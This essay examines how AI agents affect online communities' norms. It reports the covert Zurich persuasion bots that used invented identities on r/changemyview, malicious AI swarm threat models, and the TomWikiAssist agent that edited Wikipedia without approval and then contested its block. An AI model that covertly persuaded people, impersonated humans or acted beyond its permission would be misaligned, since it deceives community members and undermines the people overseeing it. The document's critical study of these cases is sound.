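The accounts also used invented identities. The moderators gave examples in a public post of 26 April 2025, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *META* (2025): a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Claiming such an identity strengthens an argument, and a reader who comes across a black opponent of Black Lives Matter also gets the impression that one more black man holds that view.

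The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after most of it was over. The moderators complained to the university that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They asked the university to oppose publication, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

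The chair of the ethics commission replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the commission would be stricter in future and coordinate with communities beforehand. But the commission had no power to stop publication, and the university thought the risks were minimal and the insights important, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

This position soon changed. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. The draft is still available because the news site Retraction Watch kept a copy.

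### The researchers' defence

The researchers acknowledged breaking the community's rules and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They wrote that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". In their draft, they added that paid participants who know they are being observed may not behave as they normally would, and that malicious operators could use similar agents without telling anyone.

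The moderators answered that members had come to discuss their views with people and had never agreed to be experimented on. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without involving its members. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk.

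The claim about feasibility conflates two kinds of disclosure. Labelling each comment would have ruined the experiment, but asking the moderators beforehand whether some comments over the next few months could come from an AI would have damaged it much less. The moderators say they would have refused, in which case the researchers should have run the experiment elsewhere.

The Zurich researchers did have a point about the limits of other methods. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with debating champions and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and found that AI was more persuasive. That study collected far more data than the Zurich team did, but its conversations were arranged, so the participants hadn't started the argument for reasons of their own.

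The check for harm was evidently narrow, since it let an automated account post a detailed first-person story of statutory rape.

### Why the deltas don't show a change in norms

A delta on r/changemyview records that an author found a reply convincing that day. It doesn't show how long the author stayed convinced, or what members of the community expected of each other.

The agents were probably very good at earning deltas, but "six times as persuasive as humans" exaggerates their advantage. Random assignment makes the three kinds of AI reply comparable with one another, but not with human replies. The human figure of 3% includes careless one-line replies, whereas the researchers had a model choose the best of 16 drafts. When they partly corrected for this by looking at individual users' success rates, the personalised replies still ranked in the 99th percentile.

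The draft does not report what members expected of one another or whether their own comments became more like the agents'. A large effect on norms would be surprising anyway, since 1,061 posts in four months is only about nine a day.

The replies designed to fit the community's style and norms earned about half as many deltas as the generic ones. This may be because a single model wrote them, while several models wrote the generic ones. But if members reward arguments in an unfamiliar style, they might eventually copy that style, so the result deserves a follow-up.

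The researchers also report that no member suggested that an AI had written the comments, although Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts. So members had little reason to treat one another differently during the experiment, and any loss of trust would have started mainly with the moderators' announcement.

### The argument about manufactured consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that coordinated agents could do on a large scale what the 20 accounts did on the bicycle forum. They claim that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Many agents that each pass for a separate person could therefore sway people by making a minority view look like the majority's. Those who are misled may then repeat the view themselves, adding to its apparent support.

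Their argument also applies to questions of fact. A crowd's judgement is useful partly because its members make different mistakes. If 11 members of the bicycle forum independently judge whether a cracked frame is safe to ride, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If one operator with the same accuracy writes all 11 replies and gives an honest opinion in each, the forum will seem unanimous but be right only 60% of the time.

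Each step is plausible, but the experiments on conventions suggest that no fixed share of agents is enough to sway a group. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. They also mention a large campaign that seems to have achieved little, the covert operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

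Schroeder and colleagues respond that people ran that operation, and that AI removes many of the constraints of cost and speed. Cheaper messages still have to reach someone, which may be easier in a small community than on a whole platform, because 20 accounts on the bicycle forum could appear in every thread the regulars read.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions of imminent mass manipulation, but a weaker one to concerns about hidden agents, because successful ones would be hard to find. For example, members of r/changemyview did not notice the hidden agents in their community for four months.

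### Hidden machines and hidden aims

The best evidence that slow, covert persuasion is weak comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them.

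Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, that is about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

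The covert chatbot hid something different from what the accounts on r/changemyview hid.

| Case | Did people know it was an AI? | Did they know it was trying to persuade them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | No | Yes, since direct replies there have to challenge the author | 9% to 18% of replies earned a delta |
| Velez and colleagues, covert arguments | Yes | No | Opinion moved by 1 point |
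| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Yes | Yes | Opinion moved by 21 points |

The delta rates can't be compared directly with the changes in opinion, but the table shows that neither experiment tested a false consensus. A person's own chatbot is a single voice that nobody mistakes for a fellow member, so its arguments are not evidence of what other people think. Some participants may also have rarely brought up the policy and so met few covert arguments. The result is a good reason to doubt that a single agent gains much by hiding its aim in everyday use, but it is much weaker evidence about whether 20 false members could mislead a forum about what is normal.

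Passing as a person may not make an agent more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. Hiding the agent's aim may help more, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot became less persuasive when people knew it intended to persuade them.

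An operator may benefit from disguising an agent mainly because members then count it as one of themselves. A labelled agent might talk a cyclist out of disliking electric bicycles, but the cyclist wouldn't count the agent as another cyclist who likes them. This is partly a guess. The laboratory game in which an AI label made no difference is slight evidence against it, though players in that game couldn't see what each member did.

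### Activists who replied to bots

In a study of a real protest movement, people's opinions also held fairly steady, but their tone became more negative. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) examined Twitter discussions of Extinction Rebellion's climate protests in November and December 2019. The bots predated today's language-model agents. Many of those that people replied to were "astroturf" accounts, which try to pass as grassroots opinion.

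The researchers compared 303 people who had replied to or commented on a bot's tweet with 184 others who took part in the discussions but had no direct exchange with a bot. They matched the two groups on profile statistics, such as the number of posts, followers and likes, and how fast some of these were growing. They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis on the 30 days before and after the exchange.

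After people replied to a bot, their tweets about the protests became more negative than those of the matched group. The change was largest among people who had been neutral and was not significant among opponents of the protests. Support for the protests didn't change detectably. For example, 7% of those who had replied to a bot switched sides, compared with 6% of the matched group. The researchers describe this as unchanged engagement, although the number of tweets did change, rising after exchanges with astroturf bots and falling after exchanges with other kinds of bots.

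The matching is too weak to establish that the bots caused any of this. People choose whether to answer a provocative tweet, and those who are already becoming irritable may be more likely to do so. Accounts with similar numbers of followers can still differ in this way. The two groups only narrowly passed the test of whether their tone had been changing in parallel beforehand (p = 0.076). The researchers also did not compare replying to a bot with replying to an equally provocative person, so the arguing may have mattered more than the fact that the other account was a bot.

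The measurements also had problems. The researchers classified 48% of the accounts in their sample as bots, and some of these were probably people. The program that measured tone relied on the wording of tweets, so it could have counted a supporter who became angrier with the government as more negative about the protests. The study also didn't establish whether people realised they were talking to bots, so it can't show what happens when members discover a deception.

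### Suspicion and false accusations

The members of r/changemyview learned about the undisclosed agents in their community all at once. The moderators named 13 accounts and left their comments up so people could read them in context. This gave members a chance to correct their impressions, but it also showed them how convincing such accounts could be. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report wrote that they would stop changing their mind online if such accounts became common, while another thought the trust had been misplaced from the start.

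Some distrust is reasonable if some accounts are fake, but members who can't tell which accounts to distrust may trust everyone a little less. This would be especially harmful on r/changemyview, where people have to admit publicly that a stranger has changed their mind. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research finding that suspicion of automation can lower trust between people even when nobody has used AI.

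Bot accusations are easier to document than trust. For *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected over 9 million English-language replies from 2007 to 2022 in which one Twitter user accused another of being a bot. Until 2016, the accusations typically contained words such as "software" and "script", and people often made them because an account was posting repetitive messages. From 2017, the typical words were "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and many accusations came up in political arguments. The accusations also became more toxic, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

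The researchers then used Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, to check 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused. Most scored as probably human. From 2017 onwards, the number of people who had accused an account was almost unrelated to its score (a correlation of 0.08). Botometer makes mistakes, and Li and colleagues also relied partly on it. Still, the change in wording suggests that many accusers were dismissing their opponents' opinions rather than trying to identify automation.

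Most of these accusations predate convincing AI text. Now that such text exists, sincere accusers have much less evidence to rely on. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) found that people often call a text AI-generated because it seems out of place, rather than because it has a fixed set of features. Survey respondents saw such remarks as attempts to police someone's behaviour. The paper also describes strong social pressure to avoid writing anything that others might flag as AI.

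The pressure to sound human looks like a norm, since members expect it of each other and disapprove of those who don't comply. It may be the clearest sign so far that hidden agents, or the fear of them, are changing what communities accept, though a community could develop this norm even if it had no agents.

The norm may also discourage good work. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that successful posts seemed more likely to attract suspicion. Accusations came especially quickly in communities that banned AI art, although a ban also gives members a reason to report posts they would otherwise ignore.

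Anyone can be wrongly accused of being an AI or using one. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads, including one by a user of the dating app Bumble whose match took them for an AI and stopped replying. Some groups may be wrongly accused more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. The paper also cites evidence that AI-detection programs are more likely to flag the work of non-native English speakers.

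These findings come from schools and software, so they may not carry over to members judging one another. But a similar bias would be a problem for the bicycle forum, which wants newcomers to explain what they have tried. A newcomer who writes carefully in a second language and gives each attempted repair its own paragraph might attract more suspicion than one who just writes "my gears slip, help".

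## How communities rewrite their rules when AI agents arrive

If members of the bicycle forum keep accusing one another of using AI, the moderators will probably have to write a rule about it. They may then notice how much their rules leave out. Newcomers have to describe what they tried, but no rule requires members to be people, to put effort into their answers or to take responsibility for their advice. Nobody needed such rules when only a person could write a plausible answer about slipping gears.

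An agent's arrival can change a community's norms by making members decide about things they had taken for granted, even if the agent persuades nobody and sets no example. Members may find that they disagree, as Wikipedia's editors did when HagermanBot began signing comments.

### Bottiquette for older bots

Reddit's bot developers had an informal code of conduct called "bottiquette". For example, one set of rules for people requesting bots prohibited bots that harassed users or answered keywords with punchlines. Under these rules, people had to ask a subreddit's moderators before running a bot there, and only humans could vote on posts.

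Members worked out many of their rules for bots by getting annoyed with them. Long, Vines and colleagues (2017), in *Could You Define That in Bot Terms?*, analysed 2,284 submissions and 14,822 comments from three subreddits where people requested and discussed bots between 2012 and 2016. One user cited FallacyBot as a model of the "unwritten guidelines" for bots because it was simple, did little and was not meant to cause harm. It looked for phrases such as "ad hominem" and replied with a definition. But when members of one subreddit debated whether something was a loaded question, it posted the definition about ten times. Its developer limited it to two comments per discussion, then made it reply only when someone called it, and finally retired it.

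Other complaints were about bots that missed the context. One bot told a member of a support group for people with narcissistic parents to turn their frown upside down.

An obvious weakness of bottiquette was that the people who built bots had the most say in it. When someone requested a bot to search women's posting histories for nude pictures, a few people objected, but more approved, and somebody built it. Bottiquette also assumed that members could recognise a bot, which was reasonable when a bot was likely to post the same definition ten times.

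### TomWikiAssist's edits, block and complaint

In the first week of March 2026, an LLM agent built on Anthropic's Claude began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones, under the account name TomWikiAssist. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the Wikipedia newsletter The Wikipedian, calls the agent's entry on Long Bets a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. The volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and raised the matter on 6 March.

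The agent then put a notice on its user page saying that an AI agent ran the account and took responsibility for checking what it added. The Wikipedian describes this disclosure as unprompted. However, *Being Flagged*, on the agent's own blog, says that the agent added the notice only after an editor had posted a warning about AI-generated text, and that it should have been there from the start (TomWikiAssist, 2026).

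An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, and a few days later Chaotic Enby used that page to ask what the agent was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent replied at length and named its operator. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) gives the same answer, that the operator had set a general direction, the agent had chosen the articles, and nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live.

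The agent next complained about the editors' conduct. It accused one of them of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. It couldn't use the noticeboard where editors normally take such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to post the complaint there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

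The complaint about identity shows how badly the existing rules fitted the agent. Wikipedia forbids revealing an editor's real identity, but it requires a bot's page to identify the operator. Each rule makes sense for the kind of account it was meant for. The agent claimed the protection meant for people while doing work that would have required a bot to name its operator, even though it had already published the operator's name itself.

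The blog posts make the agent look more independent than it probably was. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is a technology executive at a financial company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he said he had set the agent to work because important subjects were missing from Wikipedia. He called the ban an overreaction, and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The posts are therefore poor evidence that an agent will take offence without prompting. Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent, though another pointed out that they would have to deal with it in the same way.

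### What the older bot rules missed

Editors had been discussing what to do about AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that eventually had over 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough. Others replied that this rule was aimed at accounts that edit very fast or in bulk, whereas an agent can edit at a human pace. The Wikipedian writes that TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace and that no existing rule was designed to catch it.

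Wikipedia's bot policy covers automated editing at any speed, and Chaotic Enby relied on its approval requirement to block the account, but the rules provided no way to notice accounts like it. Editors used to be able to spot bots by their speed. An agent that makes one edit every fifteen minutes looks like an unhurried person in any given hour, but it can make 96 edits a day. If each edit takes a volunteer five minutes to check, a day's edits take eight hours.

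Wikipedia's approval process also suits agents badly. Jacobs couldn't have listed the articles in an application because he had let the agent choose them.

Unlike TomWikiAssist, which was polite and easy to identify, HermeneuticMind ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses, which made it look like an ordinary user. Editors reported it as a suspected agent on 19 March, when it was adding AI-generated text to a range of articles. It never explained itself, and administrators blocked it.

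### English Wikipedia's guideline of 20 March 2026

The next day, English Wikipedia adopted a much stricter guideline on AI-generated text. Volunteers had already organised a clean-up project in 2023, and in August 2025 the community had allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. On 24 November 2025, it had adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). That guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles. A longer version failed to pass, although the editors who assessed the discussion found a consensus for something in its spirit.

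Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and had blocked TomWikiAssist two weeks earlier, made the successful proposal. In an interview for 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Lebleu said that reports about AI had been overwhelming editors and that cautious optimism had turned into "genuine worry". The vote was 40 to 2, according to 404 Media, though those 42 people are a tiny share of the site's editors.

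News reports differ on what the guideline allows. A copy of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models from 22 March prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and may use some of the suggestions after reviewing them, provided that the model adds no content of its own.
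- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate guidance on translation.

Gizmodo's summary is therefore too strict in saying that editors can get help with copyediting only if they include no AI-generated text. The document is formally a guideline, not a policy as several reports call it. Editors should generally follow it, but it allows exceptions.

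The timing is weak evidence that TomWikiAssist caused the ban, because Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* describes the agent as arriving in the middle of an existing debate. The guideline doesn't mention agents. It regulates text, whoever posts it, and an agent that only repaired broken links would still fall under the bot policy instead. But agents did worry the guideline's author, Lebleu, who told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a person using the same model.

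According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2026 that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits, though not on pages that general readers see.

### Effort, responsibility and human authorship

Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Editors expected this long before language models existed, but they seldom had to ask whether someone had done the work, because a long, tidy article was fairly good evidence of it. Now that a model can produce the same article in a minute, the person who posts it may have spent less time on it than the volunteer who has to check the sources.

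Wikipedia editors turned the expectation that someone takes responsibility for each contribution into a procedure. The site's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content applies to people whom editors have found to have a history of using AI. If such a person meets certain conditions, such as being blocked for it, others may undo a series of their edits without reviewing each one. Anyone may restore the text, even if a model wrote it, but they have to read it closely, check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

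TomWikiAssist had also promised to take responsibility, but it is hard to see what that could mean for an agent. An agent loses very little from a block if its operator can start another account the next morning, whereas a person loses the reputation and contacts built up over years of editing.

Editors are less clear about whether contributors must be human. The guideline's stated reason is quality, because AI-generated text often violates the site's content policies. Jimmy Wales gives a similar reason in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, saying that newer models invent fewer facts but still can't be trusted to edit directly. But the editor Barkeep49 told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the encyclopedia, and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. If the ban rests only on quality, the case for it weakens as models improve, whereas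 editors who value human authorship in itself would reject even a perfectly accurate agent. The 40 editors who voted for the guideline didn't have to agree on which reason matters, and they may later find that they disagree.

### Bans, approval, disclosure and equal standards

Other communities have responded in different ways, and many combine several approaches. Lebleu said that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and German Wikipedia had recently adopted policies similar to English Wikipedia's. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, Spanish Wikipedia also bans using language models to create or expand articles, but without English Wikipedia's exceptions for editing and translation.

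Libera.Chat, a network of text chatrooms, already had general rules that kept most agents out. Bots may not join a channel without permission from the people who run it, and staff may ban software that is prone to breaking this rule. When applying these rules, staff assume that a language model might do anything its software allows, whatever its instructions. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept bringing in agents anyway, and that several wrote emails suggesting they thought the rules didn't apply to theirs. Those at the meeting decided against listing forbidden programs as examples, because operators whose program wasn't listed would take the omission as permission.

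People at the same meeting discussed whether bots that post text from language models should have to carry a label. Most were in favour, but this raised the question of why other bots shouldn't carry one too. They couldn't agree whether to require the label or only recommend it, and postponed the decision to January 2027. Old-fashioned bots had been joining such chatrooms for decades, so the arrival of agents clearly made the community reconsider what it expects of programs it had long accepted.

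Agents are a particular problem for open-source software projects because anyone can propose a change to the code, and an experienced volunteer has to review it. In May 2026, willcl-ark proposed an AI policy for Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network (*doc*, 2026). The policy would let people use AI to write code, but they would have to understand the result, explain it in their own words and write their own comments. Autonomous agents could not contribute. The proposal adapted the policy of another project, ripgrep, which had adapted its own from a project called uv, so AI rules spread by copying, much as AutoModerator's do.

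One reviewer, Sjors, pointed to the social-media app Damus, which takes a different approach and holds AI-assisted code to the same standards as any other code. This approach is attractive for code because reviewers can run the code to see whether it works. It would be harder to apply on the bicycle forum, where testing a piece of advice requires a bicycle with the same fault.

Lemmy World, a discussion site similar to Reddit, requires bot accounts to carry a label and give their owner's contact details. Bots may post only in communities whose owners have explicitly agreed.

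| Response | What it requires | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Agents, or AI-generated text, stay out | English Wikipedia's guideline; the Bitcoin Core proposal | Somebody has to recognise them |
| Approval | Someone in charge agrees before a program acts | Libera.Chat; Lemmy World; Wikipedia's bot policy | Operators have to ask, and to know what the program will do |
| Disclosure | Accounts say that they are automated, and sometimes who runs them | Lemmy World; Reddit's "App" label | Operators who want to hide can leave it out |
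| Equal standards | Members judge the contribution, not how it was made | Damus | Reviewers still have to check everything |

These responses protect different norms. Disclosure helps members know whom they are talking to but doesn't limit the work an agent creates for them. Equal standards protect quality but not human authorship. Approval is the most flexible, since a community can turn down an agent for any reason, but it takes volunteers' time even when the answer is no.

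### The case for admitting useful agents

A ban also excludes agents that would have done good work. TomWikiAssist claims on its blog that it checked its citations against public databases and fixed citation errors the same day an editor reported them. Those are the agent's own claims, but in The Wikipedian's view, too, the affair produced far more drama than damage. An encyclopedia with gaps in its coverage loses useful content when it refuses a competent article. According to 404 Media, editors and the Foundation had until then avoided blanket rules against AI, partly because Wikipedia already relied on automation and because AI tools might help editors in future.

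Most of the disagreement is about who does the checking. If an agent writes ten articles, readers may benefit, but a volunteer has to spend a weekend verifying them. Volunteers would accept an agent much more readily if it saved them more time than it took up. For example, Wales suggested having agents alert editors to news on obscure subjects that they would otherwise miss. Editors can ignore these tips, and they still decide what goes into the article.

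A community could admit an agent for one narrow job and widen its role if members find it useful, as Wikipedia does with bots. The bicycle forum might let an agent point newcomers to old threads about the same fault, but not tell them whether a cracked frame is safe to ride. The operator would have to ask first, which Jacobs did not do.

### Whether communities can enforce these rules

Enforcement mostly depends on recognising AI-generated text, which Tech Newsday notes is still unreliable. TomWikiAssist was unusually easy to deal with because volunteers recognised its style and it admitted what it was when they brought it up. On r/changemyview, a rule against undisclosed AI did not stop the Zurich researchers or help members notice their accounts.

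Bans can also discourage honesty. An operator who labels an agent despite a ban can expect a quick block, while one who keeps quiet may go unnoticed for months, so the agents that remain will mainly be those whose operators hide them. Presumptive removal has a milder version of the same problem, because an editor can trigger it by admitting to AI use and agreeing to a clean-up. Communities can reduce this problem by treating people who come forward more leniently than those they catch.

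Bitcoin Core's contributors disagreed about whether an unenforceable rule is worth writing. One of them, kanzure, opposed the policy, arguing that careless contributions would keep coming regardless. Another noted that agents and their operators probably wouldn't see it, because programs can submit code without opening the page that links to the rules. The policy's supporters mostly accepted this, but they wanted a text to cite when rejecting contributions so that each rejection wouldn't start a new argument.

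A reviewer called mzumsande gave a better reason. Plenty of well-meaning people who can't program now believe that AI lets them contribute, and they are the ones who will read a policy to find out whether they are welcome. If it only requires them to understand the code, they will study the model's output until they think they do. The reviewer wanted the policy to state plainly that people shouldn't submit code they couldn't have written themselves, and willcl-ark revised the proposal in response. A written rule can change the behaviour of people who want to fit in, even if it doesn't affect others. This fits the r/science experiment, in which a notice improved the mix of newcomers' comments.

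Communities can also control who gets in, which makes recognising AI-written text less important. Kanzure suggested that new contributors should need a nomination from an existing one before submitting code. This would keep out most agents, but also capable newcomers who don't know anyone in the project. Willcl-ark had proposed a similar idea before but didn't think the project needed it yet.

### Whom the rules wrongly catch

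Wikipedia's guideline warns that some people naturally write like language models, and says that style alone doesn't justify sanctions. It advises editors to check whether the text follows the content policies and to look at the person's other recent edits. This advice is sensible, but following it takes longer than spotting a suspicious phrase, and editors adopted the guideline because they were already overwhelmed.

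In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run forums, an editor with 16 years' experience on Wikipedia reports being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. The complaints that followed had so far achieved nothing. The same person describes a dispute over an article about Fern Cave, a site culturally important to the Modoc people of California, in which the author had to deny four times that they had used AI. The accuser had also hidden invisible text in a message, hoping that a language model would react to it, but none did. This is one side of an unresolved quarrel, so it can't show how often such accusations happen, but it does show how hard it is for writers to prove that they wrote something themselves.

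Rules that require human-written comments can also be hard on people who write in a second language. The Bitcoin Core proposal originally let them use AI to edit or translate their comments, and recommended including the original text with any translation. One reviewer thought the passage was unnecessary because nobody minds a few grammatical mistakes, and willcl-ark agreed to drop it. That tolerance is kind, but a newcomer who reads only the rule can't know about it.

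Checking sources is fairer than judging style. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff who train new Wikipedia editors checked the editors' work for AI, mainly by seeing whether the citations were real. An invented source is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence, and a person who writes stiffly but cites real books will pass. The check won't identify an agent that cites properly, but such an agent also does less harm to the article.

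Newcomers are probably the most exposed to presumptive removal. One of the conditions that allows it is that the editor is inactive, which Wikipedia defines as making no more than five article edits in the past 30 days. Someone who joined last week and has made four edits therefore counts as inactive. Editors must still have found that this person used AI, and the edits they remove must match the suspect ones in timing and pattern. But a newcomer is unlikely to know where editors discuss such findings, and if the finding is wrong, perhaps nobody else will care enough to restore so few edits.

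## What responsible influence on norms requires

Suppose the bicycle forum decides against a ban and considers letting in an agent that answers newcomers. No operator can keep a promise that such an agent will stay neutral about the forum's norms. If the agent asks newcomers what they have tried, it supports the existing norm, but if it simply answers "my gears slip, help", it teaches them that a bare question gets results. And if it replies to everything in a thread except the comment calling a beginner an idiot, readers may conclude that nobody on the forum minds insults.

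Keeping the agent out isn't neutral either, because newcomers are then guided by whichever regulars have the most spare time, and those regulars also favour some norms over others. But this doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. Most people would object more to a member who votes for electric bicycles from 20 accounts than to one who argues for them openly, though both influence the forum.

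### Better norms or a fair say

Influencing a community's norm might be acceptable because the new norm is better, or because the community had a fair say in the change.

The case for judging a bot's influence by its results is strongest when a norm hurts people who have no vote. A forum's regulars may all enjoy mocking beginners, and the beginners who leave after one post never get to object. If a bot made the regulars kinder, it would be odd to tell the beginners that the change was wrong because the regulars hadn't approved it. Fair votes also produce bad norms quite often, since voters can be tired, badly informed or absent.

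One reason to give members a fair say is that people disagree about what is better, and the operator is just one of them. One operator may be sure that electric bicycles belong on the forum, and the next may be equally sure that they don't. Members have to live with the result even if the operator leaves. A norm also consists partly of what members expect of one another, and those expectations will probably last longer if members helped to decide the norm.

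The electric-bicycle rule is a hard case for both views if most members have stopped minding the subject but assume that others still object. An operator could add 20 false accounts that welcome questions about it. The old norm might collapse, and most members would be happier. But the operator could instead run an anonymous poll and publish the answers. That might have the same effect without deception, and it would show whether the operator was right about what members think. If members would accept a change once they knew the facts, a good result does little to justify deceiving them. Giving members a fair say should take priority, but results should limit what a community may decide, so even a vote would not entitle the forum to run a bot that humiliates beginners.

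*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) discusses field experiments in which bots secretly play a part for the researcher. American rules normally require informed consent, but allow exceptions when the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to obtain. To keep the risk that low, the paper recommends using such bots only where bots are already present, making them behave like ordinary users, guarding against direct harm, and weighing the benefits against the drawbacks for the particular site. It also advises against misrepresenting facts or being "unduly personal", which would have ruled out the invented identities used on r/changemyview eight years later.

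These guidelines are sensible, but they mostly concern harm to individuals and can miss harm to a group. One example of an acceptable experiment is a bot that upvotes random content in subreddits that already have bots. No reader suffers noticeably, but members upvote to show approval, so the bot makes that signal slightly less reliable for everyone. Bottiquette, which let only humans vote, protected communities better on this point. Krafft and colleagues admit that their guidelines are probably enough to satisfy an ethics board but don't meet the strictest reading of the principles behind the rules.

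### Permission, and who gives it

Requiring the community's permission prevents an outsider from deciding alone what members will have to live with. It is also more practical than asking everyone individually, since anyone can read a bot's public posts. Krafft and colleagues also point out that private messages asking for consent might intrude more than the experiment itself.

A community can permit a program to take part in shared threads, but that permission doesn't cover everything the program might do to individuals. The moderators of r/changemyview could have agreed to AI-written replies, but they had no right to consent on a member's behalf to having a model guess that person's ethnicity and politics from old posts.

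How much permission an operator needs should depend on what the program can do. A moderator's approval is enough for a bot that repairs broken links, but an agent that judges whether a comment was respectful needs a discussion that ordinary members know about. That discussion takes volunteers' time, and the forum will sometimes refuse a useful agent as a result.

A more serious problem is that established members can use the permission requirement to protect themselves from newcomers. The voters are people the forum already works for. If 30 regulars vote and 400 newcomers a year ask questions, an agent that helps the newcomers but annoys the regulars will probably lose the vote.

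The forum could reduce this problem by polling everyone who has posted in the past three months, including people who posted once and left, and publishing newcomers' answers separately. The regulars could still overrule them, but they would have to do it openly. Permission should expire after, say, six months, so that people who joined in the meantime get a vote. These steps still leave out anyone who read the forum and never dared to post. But dropping the requirement for permission would leave the decision to the operator, whom the newcomers didn't choose either.

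### Disclosure, and whether labels weaken helpful bots

Disclosure prevents members from counting a program as one of themselves. It also protects the trust that all members rely on. Economists generally forbid deception in experiments. Krafft and colleagues say the main reason is practical, since people who expect tricks behave differently even in honest experiments. Similarly, each hidden agent that members of an online community discover makes them slightly more suspicious of honest newcomers, and its operator doesn't suffer the harm.

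The usual objection to labeling bots is that a label may make a helpful bot less effective. The evidence is mixed, since members responded better to an account that seemed human in one Reddit study and to bots that disclosed what they were in another.

Even when a label weakens a bot's influence, some of the influence lost depended on members mistaking the bot for a person. In the Reddit award experiment, the accounts chose the reasons for their awards at random, so a user could be praised for clear logic in a post that had none. People who wrote back to thank the "human" would probably have wanted to know that. Oda and colleagues had ethical approval but acknowledge that they used mild deception without consent. They thought contacting each recipient afterwards was impractical and planned a public post on Reddit instead. They still concluded that automated agents need transparent labels.

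### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Cobalt (2026), a law firm, notes that it did not change this date. Only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content had a later deadline, 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market.

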